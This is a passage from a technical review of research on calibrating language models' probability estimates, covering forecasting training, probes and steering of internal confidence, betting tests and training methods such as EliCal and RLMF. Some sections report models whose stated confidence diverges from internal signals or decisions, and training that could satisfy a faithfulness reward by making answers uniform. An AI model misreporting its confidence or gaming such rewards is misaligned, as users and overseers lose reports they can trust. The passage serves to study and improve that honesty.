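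The main objection is that training can't supply facts the model doesn't have. Mantic, a British forecasting company, tested this on a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI and described the results in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). Forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 is perfect foresight. With Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training on about 10,000 questions raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Without the tools, training added only 3 points, and the model never matched the untrained model that had them. Even with the research, further training eventually stopped helping.

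Training may also have taught Mantic's model facts about the test period, because some of the training questions were about events as late as December 2025 and the test tournament took place in the second quarter of that year. This overlap matters less for the comparison between training with and without research, because it applied to both.

Training a model to search does help. When Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles that their trained model had found, instead of those found by the original, the Brier loss fell by 0.011 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.012 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gains are small compared with the effect of seeing the market price, which lowered the frontier models' losses by 0.055 to 0.075 in *Do Your Own Research*, several times more than any effect of training in that study. The price evidently reflected information that the models hadn't found or had misjudged,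 so better research could still improve their forecasts considerably.

Each new model also makes some of the existing training questions obsolete, because a question is useful only if the model doesn't already know the outcome. Paleka and colleagues add that developers now release models sooner after their knowledge cutoffs, which leaves fewer resolved events to test them on.

Some events are also inherently unpredictable. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier loss of *p*(1 − *p*) on an event with probability *p*, and nobody knows how close the best forecasters are to that minimum. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign that little room for improvement remains. The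 essay argues that sport is a poor guide to other events because leagues deliberately keep contests even, and it gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans.

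## Comparing what a model states with what its internals indicate

Brier losses and ECE compare stated probabilities with outcomes, so they can't show whether a model that states 60% also holds 60% internally. Testing that requires a second estimate of the model's belief in the same claim, taken from its internals or its behaviour.

### How to run the comparison

1. Choose the internal measure before looking at any results, and fix its details: which token's probability to use, how many samples to draw and at what temperature, or which layer the probe reads. The measures can disagree badly, so a researcher who chooses afterwards can pick whichever one flatters the model.
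2. Collect a stated probability for exactly the same items. If the model reasons first, take both numbers from the same piece of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each attempt. About half of the variation within a case depended on which reasoning the model had written, so numbers from separate runs can differ even when each is an honest report.
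3. Compare the two numbers item by item, using both their correlation and the average gap between them, and only then compare their averages.
4. Score each number separately against the outcomes.

Suppose a model's internal beliefs about four claims average 60%, and the first two claims are true. The last two columns give two sets of probabilities that it might state:

| | Internal belief | Stated, set A | Stated, set B |
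|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 (true) | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| Claim 2 (true) | 80% | 70% | 97% |
| Claim 3 (false) | 40% | 70% | 89% |
| Claim 4 (false) | 30% | 50% | 87% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 93% |
| Average gap from belief | | 25 points | 33 points |
| Correlation with belief | | 0 | 1 |
| Brier loss | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The numbers in Set A have exactly the right average but are unrelated to the beliefs, while those in Set B are far too high but rise and fall with the beliefs. A would pass and B would fail whether we compared averages or used the Brier loss.

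### Weak agreement on single items

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated and internal confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. On the eight multiple-choice tasks, the models stated their confidence as a score from 0 to 10, and the internal measure was the probability of the chosen option's token relative to the other options.

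The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when averaged within each combination of model, task and prompt, but item by item the correlation averaged only 0.135. The 0.48 comes largely from mixing two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, tend to score higher on both measures than base models. The correlation between averages was about zero among the instruction-tuned models alone and 0.26 among the base models.

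The correlation is weak partly because the internal measure varies little. Instruction-tuned models gave their chosen option an average probability of about 0.88, and the larger ones often gave it nearly 1. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model is misreporting.

Instruction tuning had mixed effects. The item-level correlation was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.17 vs. 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance). But the instruction-tuned models' stated scores were further from the token probabilities, and their ECE was higher (0.29 vs. 0.19).

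Prompts mostly changed how confident the models sounded. In a test on three models, praising the models before the question raised their average stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10 and cut the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, had a similar effect, though the irrelevant remarks reduced the correlation less, to 0.18. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no significant difference, so asking for a faithful number doesn't seem to be enough to get one.

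The choice of example scores in the prompt mattered more. When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores bunched together and the correlation fell. Across the study, models with more varied scores had higher correlations but also larger gaps between the two measures. Spreading out the scores can therefore improve the ranking without narrowing the gap.

Agreement between stated and internal confidence can also be misleading. The models did poorly on a task that asked which misspelling of a film or band name was a joke, yet their stated and internal confidence agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both reflected how familiar the names looked.

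For the other two tasks, which had open-ended answers, the researchers sampled five answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much the groups varied. The correlation between this measure and stated confidence reached 0.59 for one instruction-tuned Llama model on trivia, but it was close to zero for most base models on questions about a passage. The models in this study are fairly small, and the stronger models discussed below have better results.

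### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A linear probe has one weight for each activation, so its weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's output. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to the model's accuracy when prompted only for a solution, and another to the confidence it stated when prompted to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

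Comparing single directions could miss a relationship spread over several, so the researchers also found ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. Deleting all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and deleting the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. When producing its confidence rating, the network apparently makes very little use of the information that best predicts whether it will be right.

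The relationship changed when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar calculated each direction for this test by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. The similarity between the two directions rose to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it had to rate and solve in the same response. This negative similarity means that activations associated with higher stated confidence were associated with lower accuracy.

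They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for confidence. But the rating comes first in their joint prompt, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The written reasoning can't have caused the reversal, so asking for a solution seems to be enough to cause it. Researchers should run the comparison with the prompt that users will see. Methods such as RLCR have the model give its answer and confidence in one output, so a test that elicits them separately could give a different result.

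#### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes by adding it to the activations as the model responded. They built the steering direction from 11 versions of each rating prompt, ranging from one that told the model it was probably wrong to one that let it answer freely. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%, which removes the effect of the question itself. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong steering one way, and 86% with equally strong steering the other way.

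They then used steering to correct each rating. The accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of solving a problem, and a table built from other problems gave the steering strength that would produce that rating on average. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These results average 50 ratings per problem, so a user who asks only once would see larger errors.

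The experiment shows that researchers can make the stated number follow a probe's output, but not that the new number is what the model believes. Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent confidence differently. Other methods avoid steering by training the model to match an internal measure.

### Inside a model trained to forecast

The evidence most relevant to outcome training comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, in which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues examined Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Its developers trained it from Qwen3-8B to forecast events, using a method based on RLVR. The paper doesn't give the exact reward, so the model's faults can't be attributed to any particular scoring rule.

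The researchers fitted a probe to predict whether each forecast would turn out right, then tested it on ten forecasts for each of 302 questions from OpenForesight, the news-based dataset of Chandak and colleagues. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The main problem was overconfidence at high stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

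However, the probe ranked forecasts no better than the stated probabilities did (an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758). A lookup table that turned 93% into 70% and 75% into 44% would therefore have achieved much of the same improvement without using the model's internals. Sarfati and colleagues tried such a correction on a mathematics model they had trained with DCPO. The corrected stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probabilities, the best alternative.

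The probe also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did in GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691. Part of that advantage could have come from probabilities the model had already drafted in its reasoning, but the probe still led by 0.110 after the researchers removed those cases. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left a lead of 0.055, which could be chance. Training on forecasts may have already taught the Eternis model to express distinctions that general models leave out of their stated confidence. That would fit the earlier argument that outcome scoring rewards finer beliefs, but because these are different models, a proper test would compare one model before and after training.

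#### What the written reasoning adds

The forecasts were largely settled before the model wrote any reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer immediately. This answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions, and its stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, probes that used only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

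In a further experiment, the researchers changed the evidence in the prompt and tracked how the model's stated probability and a probe's reading of its internals moved. They removed one news article in 1,303 cases and added a misleading one in 489. The stated probability and the probe's reading moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. This figure measures how often the two agreed, not how accurate the model's forecasts were.

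The written reasoning was a worse guide to what had changed. In 23% of the cases where removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 points, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Even in those cases, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. The stated probability followed the internal signal fairly well, but a reader can't rely on the written reasoning to find out which evidence mattered.

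### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Bets can test whether a model acts on its stated probabilities, without using a probe. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents. By the model's estimate, the contract is worth 60 cents, so the model should buy it. If it bets against the event instead, its stated probability isn't guiding its decision.

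Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models would bet in line with their own probabilities on open Metaculus questions. They obtained each model's probability, both from its token probabilities and by asking for a number, then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. The models bet on the side favoured by their own probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of the model's money, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been.

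Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so failing to understand bets doesn't explain the results. The market price in the prompt might explain some of them. The prompt called the market fair, so a model could reasonably lower its estimate from 60% toward the market's 40%. That would justify a smaller bet, but betting on the opposite side would make sense only if the estimate fell below 40%.

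Newer models do much better. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a probability above which to act, as the relative penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. For instance, a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking at any probability above one third. Weaker models often acted only at a higher internal belief when the choice was worded as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds it was given. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted their other responses over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining responses.

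#### Information that shows up only in decisions

A stated probability can guide a model's decisions and still omit information that the model uses to make them. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for every patient in two groups but diagnoses it only in the first group. If a larger share of the first group turns out to have the disease, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probabilities did not.

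Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5. In all 16 combinations of task and model setup, the model's decision helped predict the true diagnosis even when its stated probability was already taken into account. Adding the decision to a statistical prediction of the diagnosis reduced the prediction's error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. The decision still added information after the stated probabilities were recalibrated, so a probability can be calibrated to outcomes and still omit information the model uses.

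Random variation between runs could explain some of this effect. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, to keep one from influencing the other. If the model's estimate varies a little between runs, the probability and the decision together will predict the diagnosis better than either alone, even if the stated probability matches the model's estimate in that run. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient would show how much of the effect is noise.

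### Whether a probe finds beliefs

The main objection to the probe studies is that researchers fit the probes to outcomes, so a probe may show what someone could infer from the activations rather than what the model believes. For example, a model's activations must encode that a question is about lower-division football for the model to answer it. If the model gets 20% of such questions right, a probe fitted to those outcomes can output 20% even if the model contains no such estimate.

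Something similar could have happened in the forecasting study. The 8-billion-parameter model was right at least 86% of the time when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could rank forecasts better than chance just by detecting passages that seemed to settle the question. The probe's lower ECE is even weaker evidence of a hidden belief, because fitting a probe to outcomes trains it to match success rates.

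In the mathematics experiment, Sarfati and colleagues also fitted probes to random labels and to shuffled activations, and both did no better than chance, so the activations do contain information about correctness, though the model might never use it. Their forecasting probe kept its lower ECE on sports questions (0.064 against 0.089) and on questions from Al Jazeera articles (0.140 against 0.178), which makes it less likely that the probe had only memorised success rates for particular topics. But the trivia probe failed on medical questions, so not every probe transfers this well.

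Another reply is to fit probes without using outcomes, which keeps the outcomes from leaking into the result. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes fitting several probes, each to a different layer, so that their readings agree with one another and are consistent across rewordings and related events. As with other consistency methods, though, the probes could end up tracking something other than truth.

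*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* counts a representation as belief-like only if it affects the model's behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the representation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that steering activations changed how often models declined to answer. It attributes 67% of the effect to changes in the models' confidence and 26% to changes in how readily they abstained at a given confidence. At least some internal confidence signals therefore affect behaviour, but this doesn't show that a probe fitted to outcomes has found the same signals.

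Two experiments would help decide whether the probe has found what the model believes. The first would collect claims on which the probe and the stated probability disagree, such as a claim the model states at 90% and the probe puts at 40%. Without mentioning confidence, the researchers would offer the model a 65-cent contract that pays $1 if the claim is true. If the model refuses, and also looks for more evidence or gives up its answer when challenged, the 40% describes its behaviour better than the 90%. If it buys the contract and defends its answer, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use.

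The second experiment would push the activations along the probe's direction. If the probe measures a belief, raising its reading should change the probability the model states and also make the model more likely to bet and less likely to check its answer. Equally large pushes in random directions should have much less effect. A classifier given only the question's text would be a useful control, since a probe that predicts no better than this classifier may only be measuring how hard the question looks.

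Researchers could also run both experiments on the same model before and after outcome training that lowers its stated probability for some kind of claim from 90% to 60%. If the model bought contracts on these claims at 75 cents before training but refuses them afterward, the training has changed the probability it acts on as well as the one it states.

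## Training on internal signals instead of outcomes

Outcome scoring needs questions with known answers, and it can leave a model's stated probability different from its internal belief. An alternative is to train the model to state a probability that matches an internal measure. If the model gives the same answer in 70% of repeated attempts, training pushes it to write "70%", whether or not that answer is right. This makes sense only if the network contains useful information that its stated confidence leaves out. Miao and Ungar found such information in their probe experiments.

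### Preference training toward token probabilities

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, used the probability of the answer token as the target for the model's stated confidence. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a percentage. They then copied each response and replaced the stated percentage with the probability of the token for the chosen option. If a model chose C, wrote 95%, and had given the token "C" a probability of 80%, the copy would have 80% in place of 95%. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the edited copy, without using the correct answers.

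The table gives averages over four question sets, two of which were not used in training:

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23.0 points | 48.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 38.7 points | 44.0 points |

Only Gemma improved on both measures. Its stated and internal confidence were already mostly between 90% and 100%, so most of the preferred numbers were in that range. The researchers suspect that training partly just reinforced Gemma's habit of writing high numbers. A model that always wrote 97% would be within 7 points of any token probability in that range. But the correlation also rose, which wouldn't have happened if Gemma had only moved toward writing the same number every time.

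Mistral's stated confidence seems to have shifted as a whole. On one reading comprehension set, the average gap grew from 20 to 52 points, while the standard deviation of the gap stayed near 23. These figures imply that the stated numbers were off in the same direction by at least 47 points on average.

DPO's objective may be part of the reason. It rewards a model for making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the rejected response here always contains the number the model wrote itself. Suppose the target is 80%, and out of 100 responses a model writes 95% in 60 and 80% in 10. If training cuts these counts to 1 and 5, the ratio of target to rejected responses rises from 1:6 to 5:1, which is a large improvement under DPO's objective. But the model now writes the target less often, and 94 of the 100 responses contain some other number. DPO's objective also doesn't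 depend on the distance between the two numbers, so a correction from 95% to 94% counts the same as one from 95% to 40%. The Brier loss avoids both problems because it scores every number by how far it is from the target.

The training also changed the models' answers, even though both versions of each response had the same answer. Llama's accuracy rose on all four sets, from 47% to 64% on one of them, while Mistral's fell on all four.

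### Distilling ten samples into one number

Agreement among samples usually predicts accuracy better than token probabilities do, but measuring it requires the model to answer each question many times. Distillation limits this repeated sampling to training, so that the model can later state a similar number after a single answer.

Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered experiment. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli set a target probability between 5% and 95% for each question, based on how often the model was right rather than only on how often its answers agreed. The choice between these measures matters less here than it might, because the model got all ten answers right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%.

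The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. The model could fit these targets by writing 95% every time, and it wrote 95% even more often than before. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping after this result.

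Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC of the stated confidence on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, between the scores of the model's first-token probabilities and the main probe. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so the gain came from the targets rather than practice with the format. The fix was not part of the registered plan, and it used one model and one training run, so it needs repeating.

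The repaired model gave almost every answer a probability of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, so both probabilities were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Neither probability separated stronger answers from weaker ones within the group that received it. Accuracy was still only 49.7%. Accuracy had fallen just as far with the filter in place, so training on wrong answers doesn't explain the drop.

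### Internal signals first, correctness labels second

Training a model on the agreement among its sampled answers needs no answer key, so it can use far more questions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, argue that correctness labels normally both teach a model to express confidence and correct that confidence against the facts. If agreement among samples can teach the model to express confidence, a few labels may be enough to correct it.

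Their method, EliCal, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, along with an output that produces a confidence before the model answers. The model doesn't write this confidence in its text. In the first stage, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of about 560,000 questions and trained the new output to predict what fraction had the same meaning as the model's main answer. In the second stage, they trained the output on 1,000 questions to predict what fraction of the answers were correct. Both stages used squared error.

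For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC results were:

| Source of confidence | Labelled questions | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | None | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Trained on agreement | None | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Trained on correctness | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Trained on agreement, then correctness | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Trained on correctness | About 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |

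The second row shows that one pass through the network can nearly reproduce the result of drawing 20 samples. Two samples per question were also nearly enough for the first stage, giving 0.707 on the familiar datasets, because the noise in each target averages out over many questions.

With 1,000 labels, the two-stage model performed nearly as well as one trained on more than 500 times as many. It did better than that model on MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exam questions rather than the free-text questions used in training. This suggests that the first stage teaches the model something more general than which kinds of trivia questions it tends to get wrong.

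EliCal uses the internal signal to prepare the model for outcome scoring. Its second stage then trains the same output to predict accuracy, so the final number does not faithfully report agreement where agreement and accuracy differ.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), researchers at Yale and Google made faithfulness the main goal. Their method, RLMF, trains a model to write a confidence after each sentence of its answer. The "metacognitive" part is that the model also judges how faithful its confidence is. The reward works as follows:

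1. The model answers a question 32 times.
2. A larger model checks each sentence against other sampled answers. An answer counts as 1 if it is consistent with the sentence, 0 if it is not, and 0.5 if the check is inconclusive. The average, *g*, is the estimate of the model's internal belief.
3. If the stated confidence is *c*, the faithfulness reward is 1 − (*c* − *g*)², averaged over sentences and multiplied by 12.
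4. A correct answer earns 1 more. A factual-calibration term adds 1 minus the squared difference between the average stated confidence and the outcome. Two further rewards enforce the format.
5. GRPO compares each answer's total with the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation.
6. The model predicts, from 0 to 1, how faithful its stated confidence was. If an answer's faithfulness is above the group's average, the researchers multiply that part of its advantage by a number between 1 and 2, which is larger when the prediction was more accurate.

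Suppose two one-sentence answers each have an agreement of 60%, but one is stated at 65% and the other at 95%. Their faithfulness rewards are 11.97 and 10.53, so their advantages are +0.72 and −0.72. The first answer counts as fully faithful because its confidence is within 10 points of the agreement. Its advantage grows to 1.43 if the model predicted a faithfulness of 0.9 for it, but only to 0.98 if the model predicted 0.2. The prediction changes how strongly training reinforces a faithful answer, but it can't make training reinforce an unfaithful one.

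Agreement, like a past win rate, is a steadier target than a single outcome, so a reported probability closer to it always gets a higher faithfulness reward.

For a one-sentence answer, the correctness and factual-calibration terms add up to RLCR's reward plus a constant. RLMF therefore already combines the two targets, but with 12 times as much weight on faithfulness. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, and we leave aside the multiplier in the last step, the best confidence to state is

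(12*g* + *p*)/13.

With an agreement of 90% and an accuracy of 60%, the reported probability is about 88%, so the factual term hardly changes it. In an early test on Llama, removing the factual term slightly worsened both faithful and factual calibration.

#### Results and the comparison with frontier models

The researchers measure faithful calibration as roughly 1 minus the average gap between expressed and internal confidence, weighting each part of the internal confidence range equally. A perfect score is 1, and a model scores about 0.5 if its expressed confidence is unrelated to its internal confidence.

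| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and data as RLMF, but without the self-judgment multiplier. It worked for Qwen on PopQA, the trivia set used in training, with a score of 0.75, but scored only 0.32 on science questions and 0.20 on detecting false statements in other answers. The researchers also report that ordinary training often led to gibberish after unclosed formatting tags, which RLMF mostly avoided. Some of RLMF's advantage may therefore come from more stable training rather than better self-knowledge.

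The reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but the gains carried over to nine other datasets. This transfer is less surprising because an earlier supervised stage had trained the models on 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, with sample agreement as the target confidence. Without that stage, RLMF raised Qwen to only about 0.69, still well above its starting point.

Both small models scored higher on faithfulness than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), Gemini 3 Flash (0.66) and GPT-5 (0.61). The researchers only prompted these larger models to hedge in words, and a language model turned the hedges into numbers. The format doesn't explain the lead, because the trained models still scored 0.82 and 0.83 when another model rewrote their percentages as hedges. They lead only in faithfulness, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of the questions correctly and Qwen 57%.

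### Faithful reports of wrong beliefs

After this training, a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample will say it is nearly certain of that mistake. Ni and colleagues found that agreement among Qwen's samples predicted correctness barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Training on agreement gave a similar AUROC of 0.54. Adding the 1,000 correctness labels, spread over all the training datasets, raised it to 0.82.

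The network therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were right that agreement did not reflect. This weakens the claim that matching agreement makes a model honest about what it believes, since it may only make the model honest about how often it would give the same answer again.

### Changing the answers instead of the reports

A model can also close the gap between its stated confidence and its sampling frequency by changing how often it gives an answer. Suppose it gives one answer in 60% of its samples and states 95% confidence in it. Training is supposed to lower the stated confidence to 60%. But the model gets the same faithfulness reward if it keeps the overconfident 95% and gives that answer in 95% of its samples instead.

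Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish self-description, in which a model's account of itself changes to fit its behaviour, from self-alignment, in which the behaviour changes to fit the account. Rewarding agreement between account and behaviour can produce either change. They also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency objective with useless behaviour, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict each other.

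In RLMF, the reward for correct answers could make this more likely. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's probability on one response, and RLMF keeps recalculating agreement from the model's current answers, so the target can rise during training. Suppose a model comes to answer each question in a group the same way every time, and is right on 60% of them. Agreement is then 100%, and the best confidence under the formula above is about 97%. The factual term alone would make 60% the best confidence, but its weight is far too small to lower the result that much.

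The answers did change in the published results. RLMF raised Llama's accuracy from 31% to 41%, and the Brier loss of its sample agreement, scored against correctness, fell from 0.33 to 0.26. In one comparison run that used ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 39% but the Brier loss rose to 0.51, probably because the model was repeating more of its wrong answers. In the main comparison, the loss under ordinary reinforcement learning fell to 0.20, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't consistently make it worse. The new output format and the correctness reward could also have changed the answers.

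These studies do not test whether training changed the model's confidence reports to fit its answers or changed its answers to fit the reports. The other methods fix their targets before training, so training puts less pressure on the model's answers to change. EliCal rules the problem out by freezing the original weights. Cacioli acknowledges that the repaired Gemma may have learned to give answers that are easier to judge, and proposes a cleaner experiment in which the model must repeat its original answer word for word and add only a confidence.

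A simpler check for any of these methods would be to measure agreement and stated confidence on a set of new questions before and after training. Suppose a model starts with 60% agreement and 95% stated confidence. If its stated confidence falls to 60% and agreement stays the same, its reports improved, but if agreement rises to 95% and stated confidence stays the same, its answers changed. Researchers could also prevent the answers from changing during training by having a frozen copy of the original model write them and calculating agreement from that copy.

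### Comparing and combining the targets

| Target | What it needs | What it guarantees at the optimum | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved outcomes | Many questions with known answers | Stated confidence matches the frequency of being right | The model can correct the number without changing its belief, and wrong labels mislead it |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities, but no known answers | Stated confidence matches the probability of the answer's wording | The probabilities may be overconfident or depend on the prompt |
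| Agreement among samples | Several answers per question and a way to compare their meaning | Stated confidence matches how often the model repeats the answer | Repeated errors look certain, and the model may make its answers more uniform |
| Agreement first, then outcomes | Many unlabelled questions and about 1,000 labelled ones | The same as for outcomes | The second stage can undo the match with agreement |

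If people are going to rely on a model's probabilities about the world, training has to finish with outcomes, because no internal target can correct a belief that is consistently wrong. When labels are scarce, it is still worth training on internal signals first, since they are easy to collect and EliCal's results suggest that they greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* gives evidence that calibration training mostly changes how a network translates a signal it already has into stated confidence. This is consistent with EliCal's results, since agreement among sampled answers can teach much of that translation without labels.

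Adding the two rewards together is less satisfactory because, when belief and frequency differ, the report that earns the most reward is a compromise that matches neither, like RLMF's 88%. Pres and colleagues recommend training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives, which discourages useless solutions but doesn't remove this conflict.

It would be better to use outcomes to improve the model's beliefs and an internal signal to keep its stated probabilities faithful to them. For example, researchers could train P(True) against outcomes with a proper scoring rule, then train the written confidence to match P(True). If both stages succeeded, the written confidence would fit both the outcomes and P(True). But because P(True) would then be a trained output too, its agreement with the written confidence would be weaker evidence of what the model believes. Researchers would need to check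 both against a measure not used in training, such as which bets the model accepts.
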